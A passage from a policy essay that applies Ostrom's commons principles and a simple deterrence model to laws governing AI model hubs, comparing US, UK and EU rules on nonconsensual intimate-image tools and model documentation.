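Ostrom shared the concern about weak outside enforcement. In a 2000 article on how social norms evolve, she argued that the worst arrangement may be for outside authorities to impose rules that they can only weakly monitor and enforce. Strong enforcement can work without norms, and people can develop norms when there is no outside enforcement. Weakly enforced rules discourage people from developing norms, while those who break the rules run little risk of punishment.

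### How a weak law could backfire on a hub

The earlier condition for compliance, g ≤ p × S, can show how this might happen. Suppose that a law adds a chance q of a legal penalty L, but that members also criticise one another less because they now think enforcement is the government's job. If this reduces the social penalty S by c, a member complies if

g ≤ p × (S − c) + q × L.

Suppose p is 0.5 and S is 40, so the expected loss from a breach without a law is 20. A law with a 5 percent chance of a penalty of 100 adds 5. If the law also causes S to fall to 24, the expected loss is 12 + 5 = 17, and breaking the norm becomes more attractive. If the authorities raise the chance of a penalty to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to 32. A law that drives out some goodwill can still improve behaviour, but only with better enforcement.

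The risk that a law will crowd out voluntary restraint depends on how much restraint already exists. The Colombian players were protecting water they shared, and they restrained themselves from the start. Few makers of image-editing apps on Hugging Face seem to have restrained themselves to protect the people in the pictures, so a law against NCII tools has little to crowd out. A law that made volunteers liable for mistakes in model cards would be riskier, because some already write useful cards and might stop if an error could bring a fine.

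### Laws that back community rules and laws that replace them

Ostrom's seventh principle is that governments should not challenge people's right to make their own rules. In *Governing the Commons*, she observed that fishers can often enforce local rules themselves if officials give those rules at least minimal recognition. If officials claim that only they can make rules, a fisher who wants to break a local rule can appeal to them. The principle still allows communities to use the state's help. Developers who enforce the GPL, for example, decide whom to pursue and rely on courts when persuasion fails.

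A law supports a community's rules if it lets the community write and apply them, and imposes a consequence when the community fails to do so. It replaces those rules if officials decide what people may publish and how. Most measures affecting model hubs do some of both.

| Measure | Date | What it asks of a hub | Effect on community rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Hassan's letter | 30 July 2026 | To answer questions, with no legal duty to do so | Backs them by asking whether the hub enforces its own policy |
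| US Take It Down Act | Removal duty since 19 May 2026 | To remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request | Backs the ban on such images but replaces the hub's own timetable |
| UK offence of supplying tools for fake intimate images | In force since 29 June 2026 | To remove a tool promptly once it knows what the tool is for | Backs hubs' existing bans |
| UK duty to remove images | Became law on 29 April 2026 | To remove reported images within 48 hours and prevent new uploads | Backs the ban on such images but replaces the hub's own timetable |
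| EU ban on systems that make NCII or child abuse material | Applies from 2 December 2026 | Nothing explicit if it only hosts the system | Backs hubs' bans but replaces developers' freedom to release a system without safeguards |
| EU duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Apply from 2 August 2025 | Nothing directly, since they fall on developers | Replace some of the developers' own decisions about testing and documentation |

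The European ban leaves developers more influence than the table suggests. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently less likely. If careful developers start using a good filter for image editors, that filter can become part of what the law requires of everyone else. Companies that would have ignored a voluntary norm then have a legal reason to follow it. The rule could also reward delay, because the state of the art stays low if all developers neglect a safeguard.

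None of these measures stops a hub from being stricter than the law, so they largely respect the seventh principle. But the principle protects whoever makes the rules, and on Hugging Face that is the company. Leaving the company alone would not give a vote to its users or to the women in the pictures. Ostrom also excluded cases in which a group could do major harm to outsiders. Her principle therefore strongly supports letting hubs decide how to classify models or settle disputes between developers, but offers little support for letting them decide whether to tolerate tools that digitally undress strangers.

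A mandatory government review before release, like the one MacCarthy proposes, would replace much more of the developers' own judgement. The case for it is strongest for threshold harm, because if the law applied only after a community had failed, the weights would already be public.

A useful law might simply require hubs to publish figures. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American factories had to report their emissions, and no hub has a comparable duty to report how many harmful tools it finds or how quickly it removes them. Hassan's questions would be a reasonable first draft of such a requirement. The law would let hubs make their own rules, while users, journalists and victims could see whether the hubs followed them. The figures would need outside checks, because a hub could otherwise report few harmful tools by not looking for them.
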